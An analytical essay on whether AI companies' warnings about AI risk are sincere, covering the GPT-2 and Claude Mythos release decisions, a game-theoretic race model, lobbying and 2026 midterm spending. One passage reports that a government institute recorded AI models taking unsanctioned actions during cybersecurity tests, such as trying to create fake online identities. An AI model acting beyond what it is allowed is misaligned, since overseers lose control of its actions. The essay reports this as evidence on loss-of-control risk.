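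This report is hard to read as a sales pitch. Anonymous sources get no public credit, and a company that has just gone public, as Anthropic had, gains little from a story about staff who distrust its management. Still, the same sources said that the unreleased models were far more powerful than anything on sale, which investors would be glad to hear. The report also refers to "many employees" without giving a percentage, and alarmed people are probably more willing to talk to a reporter than contented ones. It is good evidence that a substantial group of insiders is sincerely frightened, but poor evidence of how large the group is, and their fears could be mistaken.

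Neither company denied that the problem was serious. OpenAI's spokesperson said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe" and that the company might hold back "even when it costs us".

Other accounts from inside the companies are similar. After the Hugging Face break-in, a source described "a lot of real concern internally" among researchers (Axios, *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*, 2026). Fortune quoted Marks, a colleague of Coxon's at Anthropic, as saying that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Senior staff tend to know more about unreleased models, but they also tend to own more shares, so either side could cite his remark. He also said that people who are afraid keep building because they face commercial pressure and fear that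 a "less responsible" competitor will get there first.

### Does fear bring in money?

Whatever executives believe, their warnings might still attract investors and customers. Marcus makes this accusation most directly in *The revenge of Claude Mythos*. He recalls that Anthropic said in April 2026 that its new model was too dangerous to release, and that the company's valuation "leapt up after that". About two months later, he complains, Anthropic "tacked some guardrails on" and put the model on sale. He calls the routine "scare, hype, release" and traces it to OpenAI's GPT-2 in 2019, some of whose creators went on to found Anthropic.

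He offers no evidence that the warning caused the rise. Mythos was also a much better product than the model before it, Claude Opus 4.6. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* reports Anthropic's figures for both models. Mythos scored 97.6% on problems from the US Mathematical Olympiad, up from 42.3%, and 93.9% on a standard test of software engineering, up from 80.8%. Those gains would have given investors good reason to pay more for Anthropic's shares even if they had never heard the warning.

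Marcus, Serazio and Belsunces Gonçalves claim that warnings raise investment and sales. This is plausible but unproven, because none of them separates the effect of fear from the effect of the model's quality. To do that, someone would have to compare Mythos with an equally strong model launched without a warning, or show investors the same facts with and without the warning.

### How far to discount an interested speaker

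Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think this argument about executives is irrelevant. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. In *Isn't this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status*, a page on the book's website, they reply that executives' motives "don't bear on the facts about how smart machines would behave".

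They are critical of the executives. They say they told Altman and Musk, before the two co-founded OpenAI, that starting it seemed foolish, and that they advised Amodei against pushing to build ever larger models. They also accuse company leaders of saying different things to different audiences. In a 2015 blog post, Altman called superhuman AI a threat to humanity's existence, but the concerns he listed for Congress in 2023 ranged from privacy to economic impacts and left that threat out. It is odd to treat the danger as the companies' invention if they often play it down in front of lawmakers.

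The logic is sound, and it also protects Yudkowsky and Soares, who have a book to sell. But it requires people to judge the technical arguments for themselves, and most can't. By late 2026, some of the most important evidence was also in models that hardly anyone outside the companies could test. A legislator in that position has to rely partly on testimony, which deserves less weight the more readily the speaker would have said the same thing if it were false.

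A made-up example shows how much this matters. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10% chance that a new model is dangerous, and then its maker issues a warning. The maker would warn 90% of the time if the model were dangerous. Warnings are good publicity, so it would also warn 60% of the time if the model were safe. Out of 1,000 such models, 100 are dangerous and 900 are safe. The maker warns about 90 of the dangerous ones and 540 of the safe ones, so 90 of its 630 warnings are true:

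P(danger | warning) = (0.9 × 0.1) / (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.9) = 0.09 / 0.63 ≈ 14%

The warning raises the listener's estimate only from 10% to about 14%. Now suppose a false warning would cost the company something, such as months of sales, so it warns about only 10% of safe models. It still issues 90 true warnings but only 90 false ones, and the estimate rises to 50%. This second kind of warning is a costly signal, meaning one that is hard to fake because the speaker must give something up to send it.

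If a company would warn about every model, safe or dangerous, its warning gives the listener no information about the danger, so the estimate stays at 10%. Many people who call a warning marketing mistakenly treat it as a reason to think the danger is less likely. That would make sense only if companies warned more often about safe models than about dangerous ones.

The listener's initial estimate also matters. Someone who began at 1% would reach only about 8% after the warning that took the first listener to 50%. Two reasonable people can therefore hear the same engineer, trust her equally and still disagree about whether to act.

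Few real signals are as clear as the invented ones. Coxon gave up equity when he left Anthropic, which makes his warning more credible than a paid executive's. OpenAI's delay of Astra probably cost it some revenue, but by 1 September the company was saying it would soon release the model broadly, with the most powerful cybersecurity abilities limited at first to trusted testers. A delay of a few weeks is a small loss for a company of that size. Axios mentioned the delay alongside the coming share sales.

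The most important figure in the example is the rate of false warnings. A company's earlier warnings are a better guide to that rate than an executive's expression. Developers have twice made headlines by declaring a language model too dangerous to release, and enough time has passed to check both claims.

### GPT-2: a false alarm

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote unusually fluent text. It refused to release the full version because it feared that people would misuse it, above all to mass-produce convincing fake news. According to The Decoder, some researchers thought this was a wise precaution, but others dismissed it as a PR stunt.

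OpenAI softened its position within three months. In May 2019 it began a "staged release", publishing larger and larger versions while watching for abuse. Jack Clark, then its policy director, presented this to Congress in June as a prototype for responsible publication. OpenAI released the full model in November. By then the feared harms had not appeared, probably in part because other people had already released similar models.

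Chip Huyen, then an engineer at Nvidia, thought that GPT-2's staged release did little good because the work was "very easily replicable", but that it might set a useful precedent. For years it did not, and developers settled on testing their models, adding safeguards and then releasing them. In 2026, Understanding AI's *Why Anthropic believes its latest model is too dangerous to release* said that the worry about GPT-2 "ended up being overblown".

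That counts against OpenAI's judgement, and it belongs in any estimate of how often AI companies raise false alarms. It is weaker evidence of bad faith. A company that could not tell what a new kind of model would do might well have held it back, and one that wanted only publicity could have stopped after the first headlines instead of publishing the model in stages over six months. The warning was also about people misusing a text generator, so its failure has little bearing on whether a far more capable system could escape human control.

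### Claude Mythos Preview: a mostly true alarm

Seven years later Clark was at Anthropic, which he had co-founded, when it made a similar announcement. On 7 April 2026 the company said it would not release Claude Mythos Preview to the public until it had safeguards for the model's most dangerous abilities. The danger this time was hacking. In Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026), Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests models for such risks, called Mythos "extremely autonomous" and said it could find "tens of thousands of vulnerabilities", which are software flaws that an attacker could use.

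Anthropic offered more evidence than OpenAI had in 2019. It said that Mythos had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. In one test, Mythos turned known flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks 181 times, while its predecessor did so only twice in several hundred attempts. Under a programme called Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave early access to companies such as Microsoft, Apple and JPMorganChase so that they could fix their software before others had equally capable models.

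The launch quickly drew doubts. Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of curl, a tool that much other software uses to transfer data over the internet, called it "an amazingly successful marketing stunt". The title of Stenberg (2026), *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, was a joke about how many Mythos had found. Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck wondered whether Glasswing was an "overhyped marketing campaign", because it had offered so little evidence for its claims at launch. Willison wrote that calling a model too dangerous to release is a great way to build buzz, but that he expected the caution was warranted this time.

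#### What outsiders found

The AI Security Institute, a British government body with no model to sell, ran its own tests. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos solved 73% of the institute's expert-level security challenges. Before April 2025, no model could solve any challenges at that level. The institute also tested Mythos on a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, which it thought would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to finish the attack, doing so in three of ten attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model.

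These results support Anthropic's central claim, but the institute itself noted their limits. The simulated networks had no active defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. The testers could not say whether Mythos would succeed against a well-defended system, and it failed on a second simulation, of an industrial plant. By mid-May, however, a newer version had completed the first simulation in six of ten attempts and the second in three, according to Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*.

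In July Mythos produced a result that outsiders could check more easily. HAWK was an experimental digital signature, a method of proving that a message is authentic, and its designers meant it to withstand future quantum computers. It was a serious candidate for an official standard. Mythos, working with Anthropic's researchers, found an attack that roughly halves HAWK's effective key strength, and the designers then withdrew HAWK.

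Leo Ducas, one of those designers, confirmed the result. But in Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026), he says that HAWK was not completely broken and that three or four earlier attacks by other researchers had come very close. A human reached similar results later the same week. So Mythos did specialist-level research, but on a problem that specialists had nearly solved. Anthropic was also fairly restrained about the result. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described "substantial research advances" but said near the top that they did not affect any systems in use, a caveat that a company simply trying to frighten people could have placed much further down.

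#### The dispute over fixes

The most damaging numbers came in November. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) examined Anthropic's public ledger, a list of flaws the company has reported or plans to report to the people who maintain open-source software. After removing duplicates and withdrawn entries, Garrity found 217 flaws marked as fixed and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*). Since early September, Anthropic had added 4,613 entries, but the number of fixes had risen by only 15.

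Anthropic (2026) reports a higher figure, 629 patches, on the dashboard where it tracks its findings. According to *Glasswing*, a German analysis (Cornelißen, 2026), the counts differ because Anthropic includes every flaw for which maintainers have published a fix, while VulnCheck counted only the ledger entries with the status "fixed".

| Flaws found by Claude models, as of 2 November 2026 | Number |
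|---|---|
| Candidates | 37,966 |
| Candidates that outside security firms had checked | 6,376 |
| Checked candidates that the firms judged to be real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers, some without an outside check | 5,087 |
| Patched, by Anthropic's count | 629 |
| Marked "fixed" in the ledger, by VulnCheck's count | 217 |

Even on Anthropic's count, maintainers had patched only about one reported flaw in eight. Cornelißen cautions that VulnCheck, too, has a commercial interest, since it sells data about vulnerabilities and ends its review by advertising its own products. Cornelißen also cautions that the ledger covers only open-source software. If Microsoft used Mythos to find flaws in its own products and quietly repaired them, the ledger would not include those flaws.

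The shortage of fixes is also weak evidence against the warning. Anthropic claimed in April that Mythos was dangerously good at finding flaws, and that giving defenders early access would make software safer. VulnCheck's count seriously weakens the second claim but does little to undermine the first, because attackers want flaws that have been found but not fixed. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) blamed a shortage of people to check the findings, and said in October that staff had reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidates. Garrity grants that AI is an effective tool for finding vulnerabilities, but disputes that any one company's model made the difference.

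He also traced 442 officially catalogued vulnerabilities to Anthropic, about 0.5% of the year's total, and attackers had exploited only two of them. That low number is reassuring but hard to interpret, because Project Glasswing was supposed to get flaws to defenders before attackers found them. It could mean that the flaws were never much use to criminals or that the precaution worked.

The better evidence of exaggeration concerns how serious the flaws were. Claude rated 91.5% of one set of findings as critical or high in severity, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way, according to an analysis that VulnCheck cites. An Anthropic scanning service, which may have used Mythos, also reported ordinary bugs as vulnerabilities. In November it sent curl 45 vulnerability reports. Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* says that his team confirmed five, all of low severity, and classed 36 as ordinary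 bugs. Three of the others were not bugs, and one was completely wrong. He concluded that the reports were of high quality but "way too eager to call them vulnerabilities". The service had, however, rated all but one of the 45 as low severity.

Overall, Anthropic's warning about Mythos was much more accurate than OpenAI's warning about GPT-2. Mythos could do most of what the company said, and a government laboratory confirmed the part that mattered most. But Anthropic published too little evidence at first, and its models overrated many of the flaws they found.

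None of this proves the larger warning about existential risk. A model can be excellent at breaking into computers and still do only what people tell it, as Mythos did in the British tests. The closest evidence on loss of control came later, when the same institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during cybersecurity tests, including attempts to create fake online identities, according to Axios. The institute, rather than either company, made this finding, which embarrassed both companies.

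### Which parts of the charge survive

Insincerity doesn't explain the warnings in general. People feared AI before these companies existed, the richest firms in the industry mostly dismissed the fear, and many of the people who work most closely with the models repeat it in private, where it wins them no customers. Altman is the hardest case to judge because his public alarm has risen and fallen in ways that fit several motives. Outsiders can't determine whether he is sincere, and legislators don't need to.

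The suspicion that companies use their warnings to shape the rules is better supported. In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were both warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) pointed out that companies with closed models stand to benefit if governments scrutinise open ones more closely. Critics had predicted that such companies would favour this sort of rule. But someone who sincerely believed the models were dangerous would recommend it too, because nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. Distinguishing self-interest from sincere concern requires looking at whether the companies also accept rules that cost them money.

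The claim that warnings work as advertising also holds up, but it is a weaker criticism than its proponents think, because a true warning can sell a product too. A locksmith who opens a homeowner's front door in ten seconds is looking for business, but the homeowner still needs a better lock. Similarly, a bank that took the warning about Mythos seriously had a strong reason to become Anthropic's customer. Anthropic promised its Glasswing partners and other organizations up to $100 million in free use of the model, after which they would pay $25 per million tokens (fragments of words) they fed into it and $125 per million it produced.

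## How do money and competition shape what people in the field say and do?

Almost everyone who argues about AI risk has something to gain from one side of the argument. Company leaders have the most money at stake, but their employees own shares, campaigners need donors, academics need grants, and critics and journalists need an audience. Self-interest doesn't make anyone wrong, but it is as much a reason to doubt sceptics' statements as to doubt the warnings.

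### What each group stands to gain

The head of an AI company has mixed incentives. A warning can make the company look important, but it can also bring strict rules or scare off customers. These incentives depend largely on the company's place in the race. Amodei called on frontier developers to slow down in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026). Karpf replied in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. It was preparing to sell shares and boasting of a possible $30 trillion market, and it had just had two profitable quarters in a row. If everyone slowed down together, Anthropic might keep its lead.

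But leaders of companies that were behind also agreed with Amodei. *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’* (Parekh, 2026) lists Altman, Musk, Hassabis and Nadella among them, and notes that Jensen Huang of Nvidia had dissented two days earlier. If the leader slowed down, companies that were behind would have time to catch up, but Nvidia would probably sell fewer chips. Self-interest can therefore explain both the agreement and the dissent, so it doesn't help much in judging who was sincere.

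Musk's record is similar. He signed the pause letter in March 2023, the same month he incorporated his own AI company, xAI. A six-month pause for the leading AI companies would have suited a newcomer. But he had been warning about AI since at least 2014, long before he had that motive.

Employees usually have a financial reason to keep quiet, because part of their pay is equity, a stake in the company that loses value if the company does badly. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement, a promise not to criticize the company. Anyone who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly, refused to sign even though he expected to lose about 85% of his family's wealth.

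Altman said he was embarrassed and hadn't known that OpenAI was threatening to take back people's equity. Vox then published company documents he had signed that gave OpenAI the power to do so. OpenAI dropped the terms and said it had never enforced them.

The following month, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024). They asked companies to stop enforcing such agreements against people who raised concerns about risk, to set up an anonymous way to reach boards and regulators, and to protect staff who went public after other channels had failed. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report crimes, and that much of what worried them was legal.

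OpenAI's terms are some evidence against the claim that AI risk warnings are marketing, because a company that valued its researchers' fears as publicity would have little reason to pay for their silence. But the terms covered all criticism, and a company might welcome alarming statements from its chief executive while dreading them from a former employee. It is safer to conclude that former OpenAI staff made fewer public complaints than they otherwise would have.

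Researchers can also benefit from speaking out. One who resigns publicly may gain an audience, a book contract or a job at a non-profit. Kokotajlo went on to run a non-profit that forecasts the future of AI, though he could hardly have counted on that when he turned down the money.

Campaign groups need donors, as the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich has pointed out. A group founded to prevent extinction would struggle to raise money if it concluded that extinction was very unlikely. Some donors also have interests of their own. Open Philanthropy, which has funded the Center for AI Safety, gets most of its money from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic itself has given millions of dollars to a non-profit associated with Public First, a political network that campaigns for AI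 regulation. Listeners should discount that network's AI warnings about as much as Anthropic's own.

Academics depend on grants, and companies supply many of them. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla, 2021) examined AI faculty at four leading universities and found that more than half of those whose funding could be traced had received money from large technology companies. Such money might discourage criticism of the companies, whether over biased software or the risk of extinction. Public and charitable grants can have the opposite effect. In 2023 the US National Science Foundation and Open Philanthropy jointly offered $20 million for research on making AI systems safe. Researchers who study loss of control or bias get more of this kind of money if officials think the problem they study is urgent.

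Critics of the warnings sell books and newsletters too. Bender and Hanna profit if readers believe AI is a con, just as Yudkowsky and Soares profit if readers believe it will kill them. News organizations want readers, and several have had dealings with AI companies. The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023 for using its articles. Vox's parent company signed a licensing deal with OpenAI less than two weeks after Vox exposed the non-disparagement terms. Readers could cite these dealings to dismiss either outlet's coverage, but the documents Vox published would still be genuine.

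### Why a developer that fears disaster may still race

Critics often ask why people who fear AI keep building it. Anthropic answers that stopping alone would achieve little. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, a commentary on Amodei's essay of the same name, Downes (2026) repeats the company's view that a pause by one developer "would change who the front-runner is" without producing the missing wider discussion. This argument is convenient for a company that wants to keep selling AI, but it could still be correct.

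Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, turns the argument into a mathematical model. Two players race to deploy the first AGI. The one who deploys it is the leader and the other is the follower. The model uses five quantities:

- V is the value of a safe AGI.
- π is the probability that the AGI is safe when the leader deploys it.
- D is the damage that each player suffers if it isn't safe.
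- I is the leader's investment.
- S is the follower's share of the prize, which Tan expects to be close to zero.

The leader gets most of the prize if all goes well, suffers the damage if it doesn't, and pays for the investment either way:

L = (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

The follower gets the remaining share of the prize but suffers the same damage, since a global disaster doesn't spare whoever came second:

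F = SπV − (1 − π)D

To decide whether to lead, a player compares the two payoffs by subtracting the second from the first:

L − F = [(1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I] − [SπV − (1 − π)D]

The term (1 − π)D appears in both brackets, so it cancels:

L − F = (1 − 2S)πV − I

Leading is better than following whenever V is greater than I / [(1 − 2S)π]. The size of the disaster does not affect the choice.

As an invented example, suppose the prize is worth 100, the investment costs 10, the follower gets nothing, and the AGI has an 80% chance of being safe.

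| Damage to each player if AGI is unsafe | Leader's expected payoff | Follower's expected payoff | Advantage of leading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | −130 | −200 | 70 |
| 10,000 | −1,930 | −2,000 | 70 |

Both players expect to lose heavily, and both would be better off with the zero they would get if nobody deployed AGI. But a player who is sure that the other will deploy it still prefers to go first. Tan calls the range of values where this happens the "suicide region". When the damage is 1,000, a player wants to lead if the prize is worth more than 12.5, but leading has a positive expected payoff only if the prize is worth more than 262.5. Raising the damage to 10,000 raises the second threshold to 2,512.5 and leaves the first at 12.5, so a worse disaster widens the range in which players race at an expected loss.

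Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff. A country that holds back from a first strike avoids the war, so the prospect of damage deters it from striking. In his model of AGI, a player who holds back suffers the disaster anyway.

Fear can even make a developer race harder. Suppose one developer believes that its own AGI would be safe with 80% probability and its rival's with only 70%. The damage, D, no longer cancels completely, and the advantage of leading grows by D times the difference between the two probabilities. When D is 1,000, this adds 100 to the original 70, and when D is 10,000, it adds 1,000. Tan calls the extra amount the "saviour premium". It arises whenever a developer believes it is safer than its rival, as most developers would like to believe. Tan notes that Amodei has justified working at the frontier as a way to influence the industry's safety standards, and that Musk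 presented xAI as a corrective to OpenAI and Google.

#### What the model assumes

The most important assumption is that the other player will deploy AGI anyway, at the same time and with the same chance of disaster. If waiting delayed the launch, researchers would have longer to make the system safe, the follower's risk would be lower than the leader's, and D would not cancel. Tan assumes elsewhere that safety improves with research time, but he holds that time fixed when he compares leading with following.

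Abraham, Kavner and Moon reached a more hopeful result in a 2025 study for the RAND Corporation, which Tan discusses. They assumed that players could still choose whether to start a race, and found that restraint could be stable if the harm from a misaligned AGI exceeded the advantage of being first. The two models therefore differ on whether a developer can reasonably expect its rivals to hold back if it does.

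Tan also assumes that the winner takes nearly everything. This assumption fits the present market poorly, since Anthropic overtook OpenAI after years of trailing it. It might fit a future AGI that gave its owner lasting military and economic dominance, but nobody knows whether such a system is possible. His formal model has two states that care only about average outcomes, with the United States and China as the obvious example. He argues that the damage would still cancel out with more players, including companies, as long as all of them suffered it equally.

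The model shows that a developer can believe the warnings and still race, so racing alone doesn't prove that the warnings are insincere. But the model doesn't show that competition is forcing any particular company to race. Any developer can say that its rivals leave it no choice, even one that simply wants the rewards of winning.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects the idea that Anthropic is rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. He says the company leads by example, and that its practices spread partly through hiring. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He also concedes that this influence is stronger for the leading company and that "being ahead also accelerates the field", but he does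 not measure which effect is larger.

Competition also weakens safety work in less dramatic ways. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, argues that a company that slows down or keeps emergency staff in reserve bears the whole cost, while everyone shares the benefit, so companies do too little of both. They also prefer vague commitments, which leave them more room to bargain with regulators and competitors. Mengesha points to an Anthropic proposal under which a developer could lower its required safeguards if a competitor reached the same level of capability without them. The proposal is at least honest about how competition works, but the least careful developer could then set the standard for the rest.

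#### How liability changes the result

Suppose that a regulator makes the leader pay a penalty, P, if its AGI proves unsafe. The follower doesn't pay it, so the leader's payoff becomes

L = (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)(D + P) − I

Subtracting the follower's payoff as before gives

L − F = (1 − 2S)πV − I − (1 − π)P

The shared damage still cancels out when leading is compared with following, but with the earlier numbers the penalty P reduces the advantage of leading from 70 to 70 − 0.2P, so any penalty above 350 makes it better to follow. Tan's target is higher, at twice D, because a planner who cared about both players would count the damage to each. That is 2,000 in the example, and for a real global catastrophe it would be more than any company or state could pay. Tan accepts this but argues that a smaller penalty would still help, especially against accidents that are severe but survivable.

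Nobody would be left to collect a penalty after extinction. Tan therefore wants the developer to hand over the money before it deploys AGI and to lose it if it deploys without an independent safety certificate. This is stricter than his equation, in which the developer pays the penalty only if the system proves unsafe. If the developer always lost the money after an uncertified launch, a penalty above 70 would be enough in the example.

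A penalty doesn't shrink the prize, so a developer who expected total dominance might willingly pay it. Tan's other remedy is a "windfall clause", an agreement to share the proceeds of AGI with those who didn't build it first. With the numbers above, the leader would wait as long as the planner wants only if the follower were promised about 49% of the prize. OpenAI and Anthropic seem unlikely to promise each other nearly half their profits, and the United States seems even less likely to promise that share to China.

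Outside inspection is more realistic. If each side could verify that the other was years away from AGI, both would have time to be careful. But Tan warns that inspection could backfire near the end of a race, when a player that learned it was about to lose might deploy an unsafe system at once.

### What companies did when rules were proposed

If a company sincerely wants to escape a race, it should welcome rules that bind every company, even when they cost it money. If it is seeking regulatory capture, it should support rules that mostly hurt its competitors. If it just wants to avoid regulation, it should oppose any rule with real force, even if its leaders warn about extinction.

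Meta fits the last description best. Its leaders have mostly dismissed existential risk, and it opposed SB 1047, a 2024 California safety bill aimed at developers of the most expensive models. In July 2025 it refused to sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed. It also set up its own political committees that year to fight state AI laws. Meta is clearly not using fear to win favourable rules, but its doubts about the danger deserve the same scepticism as other companies' warnings.

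**Google** also opposed SB 1047. In March 2025 it asked the US government for federal preemption, a national law that would override state laws, so that rules for frontier AI would not differ from state to state. It has accepted some obligations by signing the European code. In its lobbying, Google has sounded much less alarmed than Hassabis, who signed the extinction statement and supported Amodei's call to slow down.

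OpenAI has the widest gap between its statements and its lobbying. In May 2023 its CEO, Sam Altman, told the US Senate that the government should license powerful AI models. A month later, Time magazine published documents showing that OpenAI had lobbied European officials in 2022 not to treat general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 as "high risk" under the AI Act, a label that carries stricter duties. In August 2024 OpenAI opposed California's SB 1047, arguing that such rules should be national. In March 2025 it asked the federal government for relief from state laws. That August, while California was considering a milder bill, SB 53, OpenAI asked the governor to treat companies that had accepted certain federal or European commitments as already complying with state rules.

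National rules might be better than fifty different sets of state rules. But OpenAI repeatedly preferred a rule that didn't yet exist to one that was about to pass, which looks more like resistance to regulation than regulatory capture. If OpenAI had wanted burdensome rules to crush small competitors, it would have had little reason to complain about SB 1047, unless it thought the bill would hurt OpenAI more.

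**Anthropic** is the company most likely to be sincerely concerned, though its record on SB 1047 was mixed. It first asked for changes to the bill, including removal of the state's power to enforce it before any harm had occurred. After lawmakers amended the bill, Amodei wrote that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025. Amodei says in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that the company also helped to pass New York's RAISE Act and a similar bill in Illinois. But when New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, Jack Clark said Anthropic had no official position and worried about the effect on smaller companies.

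Supporting these laws cost Anthropic fairly little, because they mainly required developers to disclose safety practices and report incidents, and Anthropic already published much of this information. A law can even help a company by making its competitors do what it already does voluntarily. In a June 2026 essay, Amodei asked for much more. He wanted qualified outsiders to test every model above a certain computing threshold for dangers such as loss of control and biological weapons. He also wanted the government to have the power to block a model's release, which could cost Anthropic a great deal of money.

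Such a rule could also protect Anthropic, since newcomers would have to pay for the same tests before they could compete. But the computing threshold would exempt small companies, which weakens the usual complaint about regulatory capture. Amodei acknowledges that people have accused Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture, and says the company has often given up revenue or part of its commercial lead for its mission. Anthropic's conduct fits sincere concern better than the other explanations, although it hasn't yet had to follow the strict law it asks for.

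Musk supported SB 1047 in August 2024, even though it would have applied to xAI. But xAI later signed only the safety and security chapter of the European code of practice, not the chapters on transparency and copyright. He seems willing to accept some costly safety rules while resisting other kinds of regulation.

The simple theory of capture also predicts that small companies will be the loudest opponents of safety rules. There is some support for this in Europe, where two start-ups, Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, pressed their governments in late 2023 to keep binding rules for general-purpose models out of the AI Act. But in California most of the industry opposed SB 1047, including large companies as well as start-ups and their investors. The exceptions included Musk, who supported the bill, and Anthropic, whose support was more qualified.

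### Rival campaigns in the 2026 midterms

The split in the industry became much more expensive in 2026, when two networks of super PACs fought over who would write America's AI laws. Super PACs are political committees that can spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with candidates.

The super PAC Leading the Future began in August 2025 with about $100 million to push for light regulation and federal preemption. Its largest donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). An earlier article, *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026), described the group's aim as blocking state AI rules and punishing lawmakers who promoted them.

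Public First formed a few months later to oppose it and wanted stronger safeguards. Amodei gave $1 million of his own money. Sledge reports that Anthropic gave larger sums to the associated non-profit on condition that it didn't spend them on elections. That condition limits Anthropic's direct role in campaigns, but funding a group's other work can make it easier to raise money for elections.

AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 congressional seats, according to a count that Stan cites from Molly White, who tracks the tech industry's political spending. The biggest contest was the Democratic primary in New York's 12th District, where Alex Bores, a co-author of the RAISE Act, was running. Stan's figures for the two super PAC networks add up to about $23 million in that race. Sledge, using federal election records, puts the total at $21.3 million, out of $50.7 million the networks spent on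 all the primaries.

The table gives some of the main results, with further figures from White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*.

| Race | AI money | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York 12th District, Democratic primary | Leading the Future: more than $8.1 million against Bores. Public First: about $15 million for him | Bores came second |
| South Carolina, Senate | Groups linked to Leading the Future: $4.8 million for the Republican Darline Graham, according to Stan. White counts nearly $4.1 million | Graham lost |
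| North Carolina 1st District | Leading the Future: $509,000 for the Republican Laurie Buckhout in her primary. Guardrails Alliance, which wants stricter AI rules: $612,000 against her later | Buckhout lost |
| Colorado 8th District | Public First: $600,000 against the Republican Gabe Evans | Evans lost |
| Alabama 2nd District | Public First: $960,000 for the Republican Rhett Marques in his primary | Marques lost the general election |
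| Nebraska, Senate | Public First: $263,000 for the Republican Pete Ricketts in his primary | Ricketts won |

Leading the Future's most notable success was the defeat of Bores, but the group gained little in policy because the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. Bores's defeat might still frighten other lawmakers, which is how this kind of spending is supposed to work. The cryptocurrency industry pioneered the method in 2024 by spending heavily against its critics, and White thinks the industry's power depended on members of Congress fearing it.

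After the primaries, both networks became more cautious. Sledge found in late October that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly on safe seats, and finished with just over $20 million. Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

The election results don't show how many votes the money changed. Democrats won control of Congress, and *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that opposition to AI data centres helped decide important races. Many of the Republicans whom the networks backed might have lost anyway. The results also don't show that voters wanted laws against existential risk, since someone can vote against a data centre because of their electricity bill.

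The donations are better evidence of what the donors wanted. If executives' warnings were part of a joint industry plan to win favourable rules, it would be odd for the industry's richest investors to spend so much fighting a group that Anthropic supports. The conflict fits a divided industry better. The donors to Leading the Future were resisting state regulation, while Amodei and Anthropic paid for a campaign for state regulation that would apply to Anthropic and its competitors. The donations don't show whether Anthropic hoped to gain an advantage from that regulation.

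### The dispute over antitrust law

In his September essay, Amodei proposed three steps. Each frontier developer would give outside evaluators the same sort of access that employees have, companies in democratic countries would coordinate safety standards and limits on the speed of development, and governments would then seek a global agreement. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. The second is legally risky because antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors that reduce competition.

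He therefore asked the US government to help or at least to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman welcomed the idea of national safety requirements but said companies didn't need to wait for an exemption or a new law to begin (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because companies can admit outside evaluators or publish their safety tests without agreeing on anything, whereas a joint limit on how fast they improve their products is much closer to what antitrust law forbids.

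On 18 September, six days after the essay appeared, four people who paid for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the companies behind them. They argued that the companies had illegally agreed to slow down, and that slower progress would make subscriptions less valuable. Their main evidence was that Altman, Musk and Hassabis had publicly supported Amodei's proposal on the day he made it. They also cited a July statement in which senior employees of several AI companies described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" and asked the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development.

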